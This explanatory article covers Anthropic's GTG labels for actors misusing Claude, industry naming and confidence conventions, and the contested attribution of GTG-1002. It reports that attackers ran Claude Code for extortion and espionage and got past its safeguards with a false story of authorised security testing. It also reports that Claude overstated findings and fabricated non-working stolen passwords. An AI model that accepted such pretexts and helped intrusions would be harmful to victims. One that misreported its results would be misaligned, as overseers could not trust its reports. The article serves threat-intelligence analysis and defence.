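# How Anthropic names and attributes the threat actors it finds misusing Claude: the GTG designations

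## How security companies name hacking groups and grade their attributions

A Generative Threat Group, or GTG, is a label that the AI company Anthropic gives to an actor it has caught misusing AI, in practice its own Claude models. Each label is the three letters and a number, such as GTG-1002. The labels come from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates real cases of misuse and is part of the company's Safeguards organisation, as Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains. The team was already using them in August 2025, when Anthropic (2025) described a criminal operation "tracked as GTG-2002". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines GTGs as the company's "internal designators for actors observed to be abusing AI". Under that definition, Anthropic can assign a number to an actor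 it has observed abusing AI without knowing the actor's name, country or employer.

Security companies were numbering and nicknaming threat actors (people, groups or organisations that carry out malicious activity online) long before Anthropic existed. GTG labels now appear alongside the older names. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, lists a September 2025 espionage campaign under GTG-1002. Knowing how security companies chose the older names, and what evidence they want before assigning one, makes it easier to judge what Anthropic is claiming when it uses a GTG label.

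### From a cluster of incidents to a sponsor

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an operation, or on whose behalf. Analysts first group incidents that seem related into an activity cluster, usually because the incidents share technical traces such as an internet address or a piece of malware. They then try to work out where the operators are, who they are and, finally, who directs or pays them.

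In *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, written for the security company Mandiant, Collier and Ronis (2023) call the grouping "tactical attribution" and treat it as the base for everything else. The next level is operational profiling, which describes the group's skills, behaviour and motives. The top level, strategic attribution, concerns identity and may produce the name of a person or only that of the sponsor or beneficiary. They write that researchers rarely name individuals or organisations and that many security teams don't need to. A team that only wants to block an intruder can stop at tactical attribution.

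Completing one step of an attribution may help little with the next, as an invented case shows. Two shipping firms find the same malware on their computers, and both copies connect to the same rented server, so an analyst groups the break-ins together. The operators type in Spanish and stop work at six in the evening, Santiago time, which suggests Chile, though for part of the year it fits Bolivia equally well. One operator reuses a nickname from an old forum account that lists a real name. The analyst may now know who was at the keyboard but still not know who wanted the shipping records. A government or a rival firm could have ordered the theft, or the operator could be looking for a buyer. Login times and nicknames cannot settle which it was, though evidence of payment or instructions might.

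The grouping can also be wrong. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) describes how analysts at first attributed all activity involving Winnti, a remote-access program that several groups have used since 2010, to one "Winnti Group". Later work split that activity among several actors. More generally, a group's methods often aren't distinctive enough to identify it. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) tested whether a group's recorded behaviour could substitute for indicators of compromise, the technical traces (addresses, domains, file fingerprints) that let others recognise the same operation. Even after the researchers added exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques from threat reports, 64% of groups had no behaviour specific to them.

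Investigators used to take a complex, well-run campaign as a hint that a state was behind it. Anthropic reports that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal", because individuals with AI models now sustain campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

### Three naming systems

Mandiant, now part of Google, names clusters and groups with a prefix and a number. A new cluster receives the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized", so that the company can publish what it has seen before it knows who is responsible. Established groups had other prefixes, such as APT ("advanced persistent threat") for state-sponsored groups and FIN for financially motivated ones. A cluster loses the UNC label when Mandiant's analysts can tie it to a group using their own data. After the 2020 compromise of the software supplier SolarWinds, Mandiant published its findings under the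 name UNC2452 and merged that cluster into APT29 only many months later. Collier and Ronis defend the delay as necessary for checking the link independently.

Google is now retiring the APT and FIN numbers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), dated 24 July, introduces two-word names in which the first word identifies the actor and the second indicates a country or a type of activity. APT29 has become ICE RELIC, where RELIC stands for Russia, and the criminal group FIN7 is now WILD COMET. Google made the change partly to merge the separate systems that Mandiant and Google's own Threat Analysis Group had run for years, but it also argues that a bare number gives defenders no context. It still uses UNC for clusters at an early stage, and has since moved some of these directly to a country name. UNC2814, for example, became DARK CASTLE, where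 CASTLE stands for China. The new style is a change of approach, since Mandiant's Collier had earlier told Infosecurity Europe that the company preferred a "sober, or even dull" convention because it did not want to glamorise the groups.

Microsoft switched from naming groups after chemical elements to naming them after weather in April 2023. The second word of a name gives the category, and an adjective distinguishes the groups within it, so Midnight Blizzard and Forest Blizzard are two Russian groups. Microsoft also uses Tsunami for companies that sell hacking tools and Flood for influence operations. It labels a new or poorly understood cluster "Storm" plus four digits until the cluster meets the criteria for a full name or analysts merge it into an existing group. Microsoft sometimes uses this temporary label even when it has identified a country, as with Storm-0530, a ransomware group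 it has described as originating from North Korea.

CrowdStrike, a US security company, uses animal names for hacking groups. *Threat actor naming conventions a big mess* (Fortuna, 2023) lists more than a dozen of these animals, including Jackal for hacktivists, people who hack for a political cause.

| Company | Russia | China | Iran | North Korea | Crime for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, before July 2026 | APT + number | APT + number | APT + number | APT + number | FIN + number |
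| Google, since July 2026 | RELIC | CASTLE | ION | NEPTUNE | COMET |
| Microsoft | Blizzard | Typhoon | Sandstorm | Sleet | Tempest |
| CrowdStrike | Bear | Panda | Kitten | Chollima | Spider |

Unlike a number, a name that indicates a country commits the company to an attribution. Analysts must decide on the country before they issue the name, and everyone who later uses the name repeats the attribution, usually without any doubts the analysts had. Such a name can also blur two of the steps above. Microsoft says Typhoon indicates "origin or attribution to China", which leaves open whether the operators merely work from China or work for its government.

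Other critics think the names convey too little. Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* criticizes headlines about the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee for naming Fancy Bear when they could have named Russian intelligence officers. That criticism is fair when the evidence identifies a particular agency, but for most clusters the evidence does not go that far.

### Why one group has many names

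The US and UK governments attribute the group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft itself used to call the group Nobelium. It is Cozy Bear to CrowdStrike, and Mandiant and Google have between them used UNC2452, APT29 and ICE RELIC. The Hacker News' *Threat Actor Glossary* (2025) adds BlueBravo, Cloaked Ursa, Iron Hemlock and The Dukes. (Anthropic chose Microsoft's name when it connected its own GTG-20006 to public reporting on the group.)

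Marketing explains some of this, but the larger cause is that companies see different things. Each one collects telemetry, the technical data from its own products and customers, and keeps most of it private. One company may see the phishing emails and another the stolen files, and neither can easily tell that they are looking at the same people. Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report Volume 2025 Number 4* (2025) makes this point in response to the idea that vendors only want to impose their own branding. MITRE adds that one organisation's definition of a group may overlap only partly with another's. So "APT29" and "Midnight Blizzard" may not cover exactly the same incidents, even if both companies are right about everything they have seen.

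Roa and colleagues collected 3,287 names for hacking groups from 15 sources and joined any two that a public catalogue listed as aliases, which produced 977 clusters. Of these, 62% contained only one name, while 2% contained fifteen or more. Groups that more companies reported on tended to have more names (a correlation of 0.88). Some of that correlation is to be expected, since each new company tends to add a new name, but it means the confusion is worst for the groups people most want to read about.

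Temporary names add to the number of names for a group because they persist in old reports. The original report on UNC2452, which includes technical indicators, still uses that name, so catalogues have to keep it.

Alias lists also contain mistakes, and the mistakes spread. The US government used the name Grizzly Steppe for activity involving two separate Russian groups, APT28 and APT29. A public catalogue then recorded Grizzly Steppe as another name for APT29, so anyone who follows the aliases mechanically merges the two groups. In the largest cluster that Roa and colleagues found, a single link joined a set of names around Lazarus, a North Korean group, to some 400 others, many associated with China. Removing that link reduced the number of implied alias pairs by almost 35%.

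In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a joint table showing which of their names refer to the same threat actor, and said their analysts had already matched more than 80 actors. Similar tables already existed, including one Secureworks had published since 2020. But according to CrowdStrike, earlier efforts mostly relied on researchers comparing what companies had published, whereas analysts from both companies worked through these matches together. An entry in the table is therefore better evidence that two names refer to the same actor than an alias on a public list.

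After the mapping, both companies kept their own naming systems and data, and CrowdStrike wrote that a single universal standard "is not practical and may not be possible". A match between two names also doesn't establish who sponsors a group, since two companies can agree that they are watching the same people and both be wrong about who employs them. A year later Google introduced its new names, including MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE for a North Korean group that is unrelated to Midnight Blizzard.

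There has been an attempt at common rules. Dulaunoy and Bourmeau (2024), in *Recommendations on Naming Threat Actors*, submitted an Internet-Draft, a working document of the body that develops internet standards. Their main rules are:

- Check existing databases first, and reuse a name if the actor already has one.
- Make any new name unique, and do not take it from the dictionary.
- Use a single word in plain ASCII characters, with a dash before any number.
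- Do not name an actor after its tools or techniques.
- Keep a shared public registry of names.

The draft gives APT-1 and TA-505 as examples of good names, and ShadyRAT as a bad one because it confuses an actor with a tool. Midnight Blizzard, Cozy Bear and ICE RELIC all break the rules on single words and dictionary words. The draft had no binding force, and this version expired in June 2025. Its first rule, on reusing existing names, is the hardest to follow because a company must know that its actor matches someone else's, and that often depends on data the other company will not share. Roa and colleagues similarly conclude that the industry could perhaps agree on a convention, but that private telemetry hinders its adoption.

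### How likely, and how well supported

Attributions usually come with words such as "probably" or "high confidence", which measure different things. The clearest published rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued for US intelligence agencies. The directive assigns percentage ranges to words of likelihood. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "almost certain" 95 to 99%, with matching ranges for the unlikely terms.

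Confidence reflects how much evidence supports a judgement, how good that evidence is, and how sound the reasoning is that connects it to the conclusion. To stop readers confusing confidence with likelihood, the directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. In a hacking case, an analyst might write that the operators probably work for a state, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the judgement rests on the login times of one account. The directive also tells analysts to separate evidence from assumption, consider other explanations and, where appropriate, say what new information would change their minds.

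The two measures are not fully independent. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written around 2019 and released later, gives the example of an analyst who says Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow but states low confidence in that judgement. The paper calls this nonsensical, and it is, because thin evidence cannot justify near-certainty. Its larger criticism is that the directive never defined the confidence levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first, and some also considered the number of assumptions or the chance of deception. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most products.

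Private companies do not have to follow the directive, and some have written their own scales. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, gives each piece of evidence default scores for reliability and credibility. In Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution*, "Mandiant Confirmed" means full confidence that some activity belongs to a named group, "Mandiant Suspected" means moderate or high confidence, and "Possible Association" means low confidence, perhaps because of a single overlap. These grades cover only the link between the activity and the group, not how sure Google is that a government backs the group.

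For that reason, a confidence level means little unless readers know which claim it applies to. Collier and Ronis give the example of a team with high confidence that an operation had a Russian state sponsor but lower confidence about which Russian group carried it out. Analysts may also recognise a familiar group at once from its servers and malware, but still be guessing about who sponsors it.

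## GTG-2002, GTG-5004 and what the numbers seem to encode

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described ten cases of misuse and labeled two of the actors GTG-2002 and GTG-5004. Both were criminals working for money, and Anthropic published very different kinds of evidence about each.

GTG-2002 stole data and threatened to release it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The actor demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. It worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and kept a file of standing instructions for it. Anthropic published a simulated, mostly paraphrased version of this file, and one of the paraphrased lines is a request to communicate in Russian.

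That request is the only public clue to the actor's origin, and Anthropic names no country. The same file contained a false cover story about authorised security testing, but the language request is better evidence because the actor had to read the replies. Still, it only suggests which language the actor reads, and people speak Russian in many countries. Claude wrote the ransom notes, so their style reveals little about the person who ordered them.

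GTG-5004 sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller had advertised on the forums Dread, CryptBB and Nulled since at least January 2025, at prices from $400 to $1,200. Anthropic calls this actor "UK-based" but doesn't explain how it knows. A model provider might infer a location from an internet address, a payment card or a remark in a conversation. These are not equally reliable, since a VPN can disguise an address and a card can be stolen.

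Anthropic published the seller's website and email address along with the forum names, so other researchers can find the same seller and compare findings, even if they cannot check the location. For GTG-2002, Anthropic shared technical indicators only with "key partners", so an outsider who came across the same extortionist would have few details to compare.

### Two actors without labels

Anthropic said more about the identity of some actors that it did not label. One of them used Claude against Vietnamese targets for nine months and appears to have broken into telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic calls it a "Chinese threat actor" in the case's heading but writes more cautiously in the profile that it showed "characteristics consistent with Chinese APT operations". Anthropic bases this on the actor's working methods, its use of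 Chinese, and its targets, which matched Chinese strategic interests in Southeast Asia.

The targets are probably the best of this evidence, since a criminal looking for quick money would have less reason to spend months on Vietnamese infrastructure. But "consistent with" is a weak claim, because a contractor hoping to sell the data to a government could have left much the same traces as a government unit.

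The other case concerns "Contagious Interview", a North Korean campaign that uses fake job offers to infect software developers' computers. The actor created four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024. Automated checks banned two of them immediately, and the actor abandoned the others without sending any prompts. With no conversations to study, Anthropic recognised the actor from internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported, and used the existing names Famous Chollima, DEV#POPPER and UNC5342. The attribution to North Korea is only as reliable as the earlier research behind those names.

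Anthropic's definition of a GTG requires an actor "observed to be abusing AI", which might explain why a group that never sent a prompt has no number, but not why the actor in the Vietnam case has none. A GTG label doesn't mean that Anthropic knows more about an actor. In August 2025 it named a country for both unlabelled actors and none for GTG-2002.

### Reading the digits

The labels Anthropic published in 2025 had four digits, and the labels it used for 39 cases in September 2026 had five. Anthropic does not appear to have published a key, so any reading of the digits has to be inferred from the cases. The first digit seems to indicate the actor's origin or type, and the second the kind of harm.

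| Digit | Apparent meaning as first digit | Cases | Apparent meaning as second digit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unclear | 1 | Cyber operations | 10 |
| 1 | China | 16 | Not seen | 0 |
| 2 | Russia | 4 | Not seen | 0 |
| 3 | Iran | 5 | Not seen | 0 |
| 4 | Not seen | 0 | Influence and surveillance | 15 |
| 5 | Criminal, commercial or individual actors | 9 | Fraud | 1 |
| 6 | Not seen | 0 | Distillation | 7 |
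| 7 | Not seen | 0 | Weapons | 6 |
| 8 | Others | 4 | Not seen | 0 |

(Distillation here means training one AI model on another's outputs without permission.) On this reading, GTG-17002 should be a weapons case from China, and it does involve a China-based researcher who used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences.

The last three digits look like a serial number that restarts for each pair of opening digits. For example, GTG-15001 is a dating-app studio, GTG-16001 is the AI company DeepSeek, and GTG-17001 is an actor working on an anti-torpedo system. The distillation labels run from GTG-16001 to GTG-16012, but only seven of those twelve numbers appear. Anthropic may be tracking other actors that it hasn't written about, or it may have dropped some numbers, so the labels can't be used to count actors.

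In 35 of the 39 cases, the second digit matches the part of the report where the case appears. All four mismatches are in the surveillance section. The evidence is strongest for 6 and 7, which fit every distillation and weapons case, and weakest for 5, which rests on one fraud case. Nobody outside Anthropic can say which digit stands for biological misuse, because the report describes its five biological cases without labels. Anthropic also withheld the countries and institutions involved because it does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

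The first digit is harder to test, because "origin or type" leaves room for choice. These are the labels that fit the pattern least well:

| Label | Actor as Anthropic describes it | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-04001 | Russian speaker in the Central African Republic running a "Russian state-directed" influence operation | Starts with 0, not 2 |
| GTG-15001 | Commercial dating-app studio based in China | Starts with 1, not 5 |
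| GTG-27005 | Freelance drone developers in Russia, "not a Russian state entity" | Starts with 2, not 5 |
| GTG-50020 and GTG-50021 | Criminal actors who speak Russian | Start with 5, though GTG-2002 started with 2 |
| GTG-50027 | Consultant building a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service | Starts with 5 despite the state client; second digit is 0, not 4 |
| GTG-84005 | Turkish company selling election manipulation | Starts with 8, though a French company selling influence is GTG-54002 |
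| GTG-30004 to GTG-30006 | Iranian actors in the surveillance section | Second digit is 0, not 4 |

Most of the oddities in the first digit disappear if location takes priority over type. Anthropic may use 1, 2 or 3 for any actor it places in China, Russia or Iran, regardless of who the actor works for, and 5 for private actors elsewhere or in an unknown location. The Chinese studio would then get a 1 and the Russian freelancers a 2. GTG-50020 and GTG-50021 would get a 5 because Anthropic describes their language but not their location, and so would the consultant in Mali, a private individual in a country without its own digit.

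The digit 8 may also stand for something narrower than "others". The four actors with an 8 are the Turkish company, an operator linked to United Arab Emirates officials, a weapons cell in northern Yemen and an exiled Iranian opposition movement. All have ties to the Middle East, so 8 could stand for that region apart from Iran. That would explain the Turkish company's 8, but a surveillance vendor that appears to be Israeli-Singaporean has a 5, and four cases are too few to settle it.

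A cyber label is reasonable for the second digit of GTG-30004 to GTG-30006, which all involved malware or research into software vulnerabilities, even though Anthropic discusses them under surveillance. GTG-50027's work on intercepting phone networks could plausibly count as cyber or surveillance. GTG-04001 remains unexplained. Its leading 0 might mark a category with no other published members, or it might be a mistake.

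The pattern can't be used to infer from the label GTG-2002 that the extortionist is Russian or lives in Russia. There are only three four-digit labels to compare (GTG-1002, GTG-2002 and GTG-5004), and Anthropic later gave a 5 to criminals who spoke Russian. In 2025 the 2 may have meant "Russian-speaking", or the team may have had evidence of location that it did not publish.

### From GTG-1002 to GTG-10002

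In November 2025 Anthropic used the name GTG-1002 for what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group. The September 2026 report mentions "GTG-10002, as previously reported", as an example of a group that built its own autonomous attack framework. That description fits GTG-1002, so the two labels probably refer to the same group. Anthropic most likely inserted a digit for the kind of harm, 0 for cyber, between the origin digit and the serial number. By the same rule GTG-2002 would become GTG-20002 and GTG-5004 would become GTG-50004, though neither appears in the September report.

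Anthropic did not explain this small change there. A search for GTG-10002 may miss everything written about the group in the ten months after Anthropic first reported on it.

### How the scheme differs from industry practice

A GTG number looks as neutral as Mandiant's old numbers did, and a reader who doesn't know what the digits seem to encode can't tell a country from it. If the pattern is real, though, Anthropic linked an actor to China, Russia or Iran in 25 of the 39 labels. It would then be committing to a country, as Microsoft does with "Typhoon" or "Blizzard", but less openly.

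The labels also don't show how far an investigation has got. Anthropic has no visible equivalent of the temporary UNC and Storm labels. It uses the same format for GTG-17001, whose activity it says it cannot attribute to a specific entity, as for GTG-16005, which it identifies as operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba.

A Generative Threat Group can be a single person, such as GTG-54004, who mass-produces political posts in Kenya. GTG-34001 covers three accounts tied to three different Iranian propaganda institutions, and GTG-14021 covers a Chinese police unit, a police academy student and a state security bureau. In those two cases the label seems to describe a shared mission more than a set of people known to work together, so it is a poor match for a security company's activity cluster.

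Anthropic publishes few aliases. It links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard and GTG-50014 to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. Many of the other actors may have no earlier name, since security companies don't normally track advertising agencies or AI laboratories as hacking groups. Anthropic assigns GTG labels for misusing AI, so a label may cover only a small part of what an actor does, and a hacking group that avoids AI would never receive one.

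### What outside catalogues record

Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and threat actors hosted by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, has adopted most of the labels. Its library entry for Anthropic's September 2026 report has tags for 37 of the 39 labels, omitting GTG-20006 and GTG-50021. The entry for the August 2025 report lacks GTG-2002 and GTG-5004 because its only tags are names of malware families, most of them from the North Korean case. A tag means that a report discusses an actor, not that Malpedia has checked the attribution.

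GTG-1002 is the most widely used of the GTG labels, but sources describe the actor differently. Malpedia's *GTG-1002* calls it a "Chinese state-sponsored APT" and lists no aliases or associated malware. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* is a campaign entry that includes the label and describes a "likely China nexus espionage actor". That is weaker than Anthropic's claim, because a "nexus" need not involve state sponsorship. The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* entry is even more tentative, referring to a "purported Chinese state-linked group".

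The catalogues differ on basic facts too. Malpedia gives the campaign's length as 18 months, whereas MITRE dates it to September 2025. Malpedia also describes a focus on military and energy-related data, but MITRE lists the sectors as technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 is the source to check before repeating either version.

### How OpenAI and Google name the actors they catch

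OpenAI prefers to nickname operations. The contents page of its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists scams called "Date Bait" and "False Witness" and covert influence operations called "Trolling Stone" and "Fish Food". In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the names "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" refer to the subjects of the propaganda. These nicknames are easier to remember than numbers and don't identify a country. OpenAI attributes the operations in the text, where it can add qualifications. It thought the "Data Center Bandwagon" operators likely worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, but it could not establish who employed the people behind "Tech and Tariffs".

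OpenAI has also used plain descriptions for hacking cases. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), subtitled "Phishing and scripting support", notes an overlap with two groups that other companies track, UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388. At least one ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that was also reportedly used to send phishing messages. A companion case, also titled *Cyber Operation* (2025), links its accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users posted evidence of their work in those groups' Telegram channel. Readers can judge the reasoning behind that link, but not the reasoning behind GTG-5004's location.

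AI companies can sometimes match actors across their different naming systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an influence operation exposed by Anthropic to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, and credited the detail in Anthropic's reporting for the match. Anthropic, in turn, found GTG-54004 after OpenAI passed on a tip about suspicious activity in Kenya.

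Google does not need a separate set of names because it was tracking hacking groups long before it had a chatbot. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that UNC2814 and APT27 misused Gemini, and it uses Google's existing names for both groups. A defender who has studied APT27 can therefore add the new behaviour to existing records. Most GTG labels have no earlier records to add to, so a defender has to start from Anthropic's report.

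When Google Threat Intelligence Group changed its naming system two months later, APT27 became SHORE CASTLE. Google published a table of selected old and new names and kept the old ones searchable.

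## GTG-1002: a state attribution and the dispute over its evidence

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign, detected in mid-September, in which the attackers used Claude Code to do most of the work of breaking into organisations' computers. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets. It labelled the actor GTG-1002 (probably the same group as the later GTG-10002) and called it a Chinese state-sponsored group. Naming a sponsor is the hardest step in attribution, and Anthropic published very little evidence of state sponsorship at the time.

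### How the wording changed

Anthropic released a blog post and a full report on the same day and worded the attribution differently in each. In the blog post, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the actor was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The report's opening summary had no such qualifier, so a reader who opened only the report could have taken the attribution as established fact.

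Anthropic seems to have noticed the difference. A third-party copy of the report includes a changelog dated 17 November, in which Anthropic says it updated the summary to clarify its high confidence. Two other documents are consistent with that date. A copy of the report posted on another site on 16 November still has the unqualified wording. On 2 December two US senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), wrote to the National Cyber Director and quoted "with high confidence" from page 3 of the report. The summary started on page 2 in the first version, and another passage the senators quoted is also one page later than it was originally, which could be because Anthropic added a page for the changelog.

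An analyst with high confidence can still be wrong, and the first version of the summary did not allow for that. Anthropic made a separate correction to the blog post on 14 November, which changed only the description of the attack's speed, from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

The wording changed again when Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified to Congress. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

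| Date | Source | Wording of the attribution | Confidence or likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic's blog post | "Chinese state-sponsored group" | High confidence |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic's report, first version | "Chinese state-sponsored group" | None given |
| 17 December 2025 | Graham's written testimony | "CCP-sponsored group", and later "affiliated with the CCP" | High confidence |
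| 17 December 2025 | Graham's spoken testimony | "sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party" | None given |
| Undated | MITRE ATT&CK | "China nexus espionage actor" | "Likely" |

"Affiliated" is a weaker word than "sponsored", and Graham used both for the same judgement. MITRE's "nexus" is weaker still.

Anthropic also gave a single confidence level for the claims that the operators were Chinese, that they formed one group, and that a state sponsored them.

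### What the first report contained

A few details in the report bear on the actor's identity. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, a plausible list for an intelligence service. Anthropic described the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated. It also wrote that "evidence suggests" the actor handed its access to additional teams once the first intrusions had met their intelligence goals. Such a handoff points to an organisation, though criminals also pass on access to networks they break into, usually by selling it.

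None of this is specific to China. Anthropic named no victims, published no indicators of compromise and did not connect GTG-1002 to any group that security companies already tracked. The New York Times noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers (the article also ran in The Star as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack*, 2025).

The attackers were harder to identify because they relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security testers use every day, and wrote little malware that analysts could match to a known group. The campaign's size is also weak evidence of state backing, since Anthropic warned in the same report that less well-resourced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale.

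### The evidence Anthropic gave later

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the missing reasoning in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that the actor's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors. The targets also matched what he thought China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency, would have wanted. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared not to work on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not share.

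Graham gave a similar list in his written testimony a month later. He cited technical evidence from the network the actor used to disguise its access to Claude, the match between the actor's targets and known targets of the Chinese Communist Party, and activity that followed a Chinese work schedule, with breaks for lunch and national holidays.

The working hours got a lot of attention, but they are weak evidence of a sponsor. Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share China's time zone, so narrowing down the location depends mostly on the holidays, which neither man named. China's long National Day holiday begins on 1 October, and Anthropic's ten-day investigation, which began in mid-September, should have ended before then. The operators may have been active for longer than the period Anthropic described, or Klein may have meant a lesser holiday.

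Automation also makes the timing of the activity harder to interpret. In the examples Anthropic published, Claude worked alone for one to six hours, and then a human spent 2 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Analysts would have to separate the operators' own inputs from the automated requests to find a lunch break in those records. Even a clear pattern of office hours would be as consistent with a private hacking company as with a ministry.

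The overlap in infrastructure is better evidence, because it could tie GTG-1002 to actors whose sponsors other investigators have studied for years. Graham told the committee that the actor controlled the network it hid behind. If the actor had rented a commercial service instead, an overlap would mean much less, because unrelated groups can rent the same one. But Anthropic has not published how it knows who controlled the network, or which earlier actors the overlap involves. The overlap could be anything from one shared address to dozens of servers.

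Anthropic also did not identify GTG-1002 as one of those earlier actors. This caution is normal if the match was only partial, but it leaves outsiders with no earlier research to check the claim against.

Based on the public evidence, the operators probably worked from China, and it is plausible that the Chinese state sponsored them. High confidence that it did would have to come mainly from the infrastructure or from the evidence Klein withheld, and the public can inspect neither.

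### The missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report had no indicators of compromise and described only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. In a post quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he suggested that Anthropic had left the indicators out because it did not want its account challenged. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

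Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that without the technical evidence, other organisations cannot check whether they were victims too. Murray noted that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. Investigators can evidently accuse China and still publish their technical evidence.

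Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. Graham repeated under oath that Anthropic had taken steps to share the indicators with partners, including other leading AI labs. Anthropic also notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities.

This is a reasonable answer for the victims Anthropic knew about and its partners. It does not help outside researchers who want to test the attribution, or any victims Anthropic missed. Anthropic could easily have missed some if the actor also worked without Claude.

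Klein did not explain why the public couldn't have the indicators. There are legitimate reasons to withhold them: attackers can learn from a published list which of their servers investigators have found, and publication can sometimes expose a victim. Beaumont's explanation is possible, but a company afraid of being contradicted would take a risk by sending the same data to its competitors.

Publishing the indicators would have let security companies check for overlaps with groups they already knew, though it would not have proved who sponsored GTG-1002. The companies said they needed to be able to make this check, according to Qasim (2025) in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*. Anthropic did publish indicators for some of its 2026 cases.

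Within a day of publication, Mike Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, complained in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure* that Anthropic had not explained its method. He also observed that no government intelligence agency had yet publicly backed the attribution, but added that none of this made it wrong. Klein and Graham have since outlined the reasoning, which weakens the complaint about method, but the underlying data is still private.

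### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic acknowledged in the report that "we only have visibility into Claude usage". It was discussing whether attackers were misusing other companies' models in the same way, but the limitation also affects attribution. Anthropic could see what the operators asked for and what Claude sent back, but it had no direct view of the operators' other computers, their conversations with a superior or a client, or what the additional teams did with the access they received.

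Some of the evidence Anthropic could see was also unreliable. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that did not work. An investigator who relied only on Claude's summaries might count break-ins that never happened. The target list is more reliable evidence because human operators chose the targets.

Victims and government agencies could fill some of these gaps. A victim may have its own records of the intrusion, and an intelligence agency may know who runs a particular server. Anthropic was in contact with both, but that doesn't mean the agencies agreed with its conclusion.

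### Why would a Chinese state group use Claude?

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state-sponsored group would have done better to build something in-house. American AI companies watch for misuse and have large security teams, so an operation run through Claude was likely to be caught. Saade concluded that the hackers "did want to be seen", perhaps to show Washington what they could do.

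That theory keeps the attribution to China but changes the motive, and it fits poorly with how the operators behaved. They disguised their connections, spread the work over many accounts, and told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing. People who wanted publicity would have had less reason to do this.

Graham offered a simpler explanation, that the group used Claude because American models were the best available, especially at coding and at working autonomously. Microsoft and OpenAI had already reported state actors using American AI tools, and in August Anthropic had described the nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets. Using Claude was a risk, but other groups had taken it before, so the choice is little reason to doubt that a state was involved.

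### Anthropic's interest in the story

Some critics thought the disclosure was advertising. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued that it made Claude look powerful and Anthropic look responsible. The hackers' preference for Claude over a Chinese model such as DeepSeek also reflected well on the company and the American AI industry. Jones described who benefited but did not say that Anthropic had made anything up. She also cited research suggesting that scandals generally harm a company's image, so admitting that spies had used its product carried some commercial risk.

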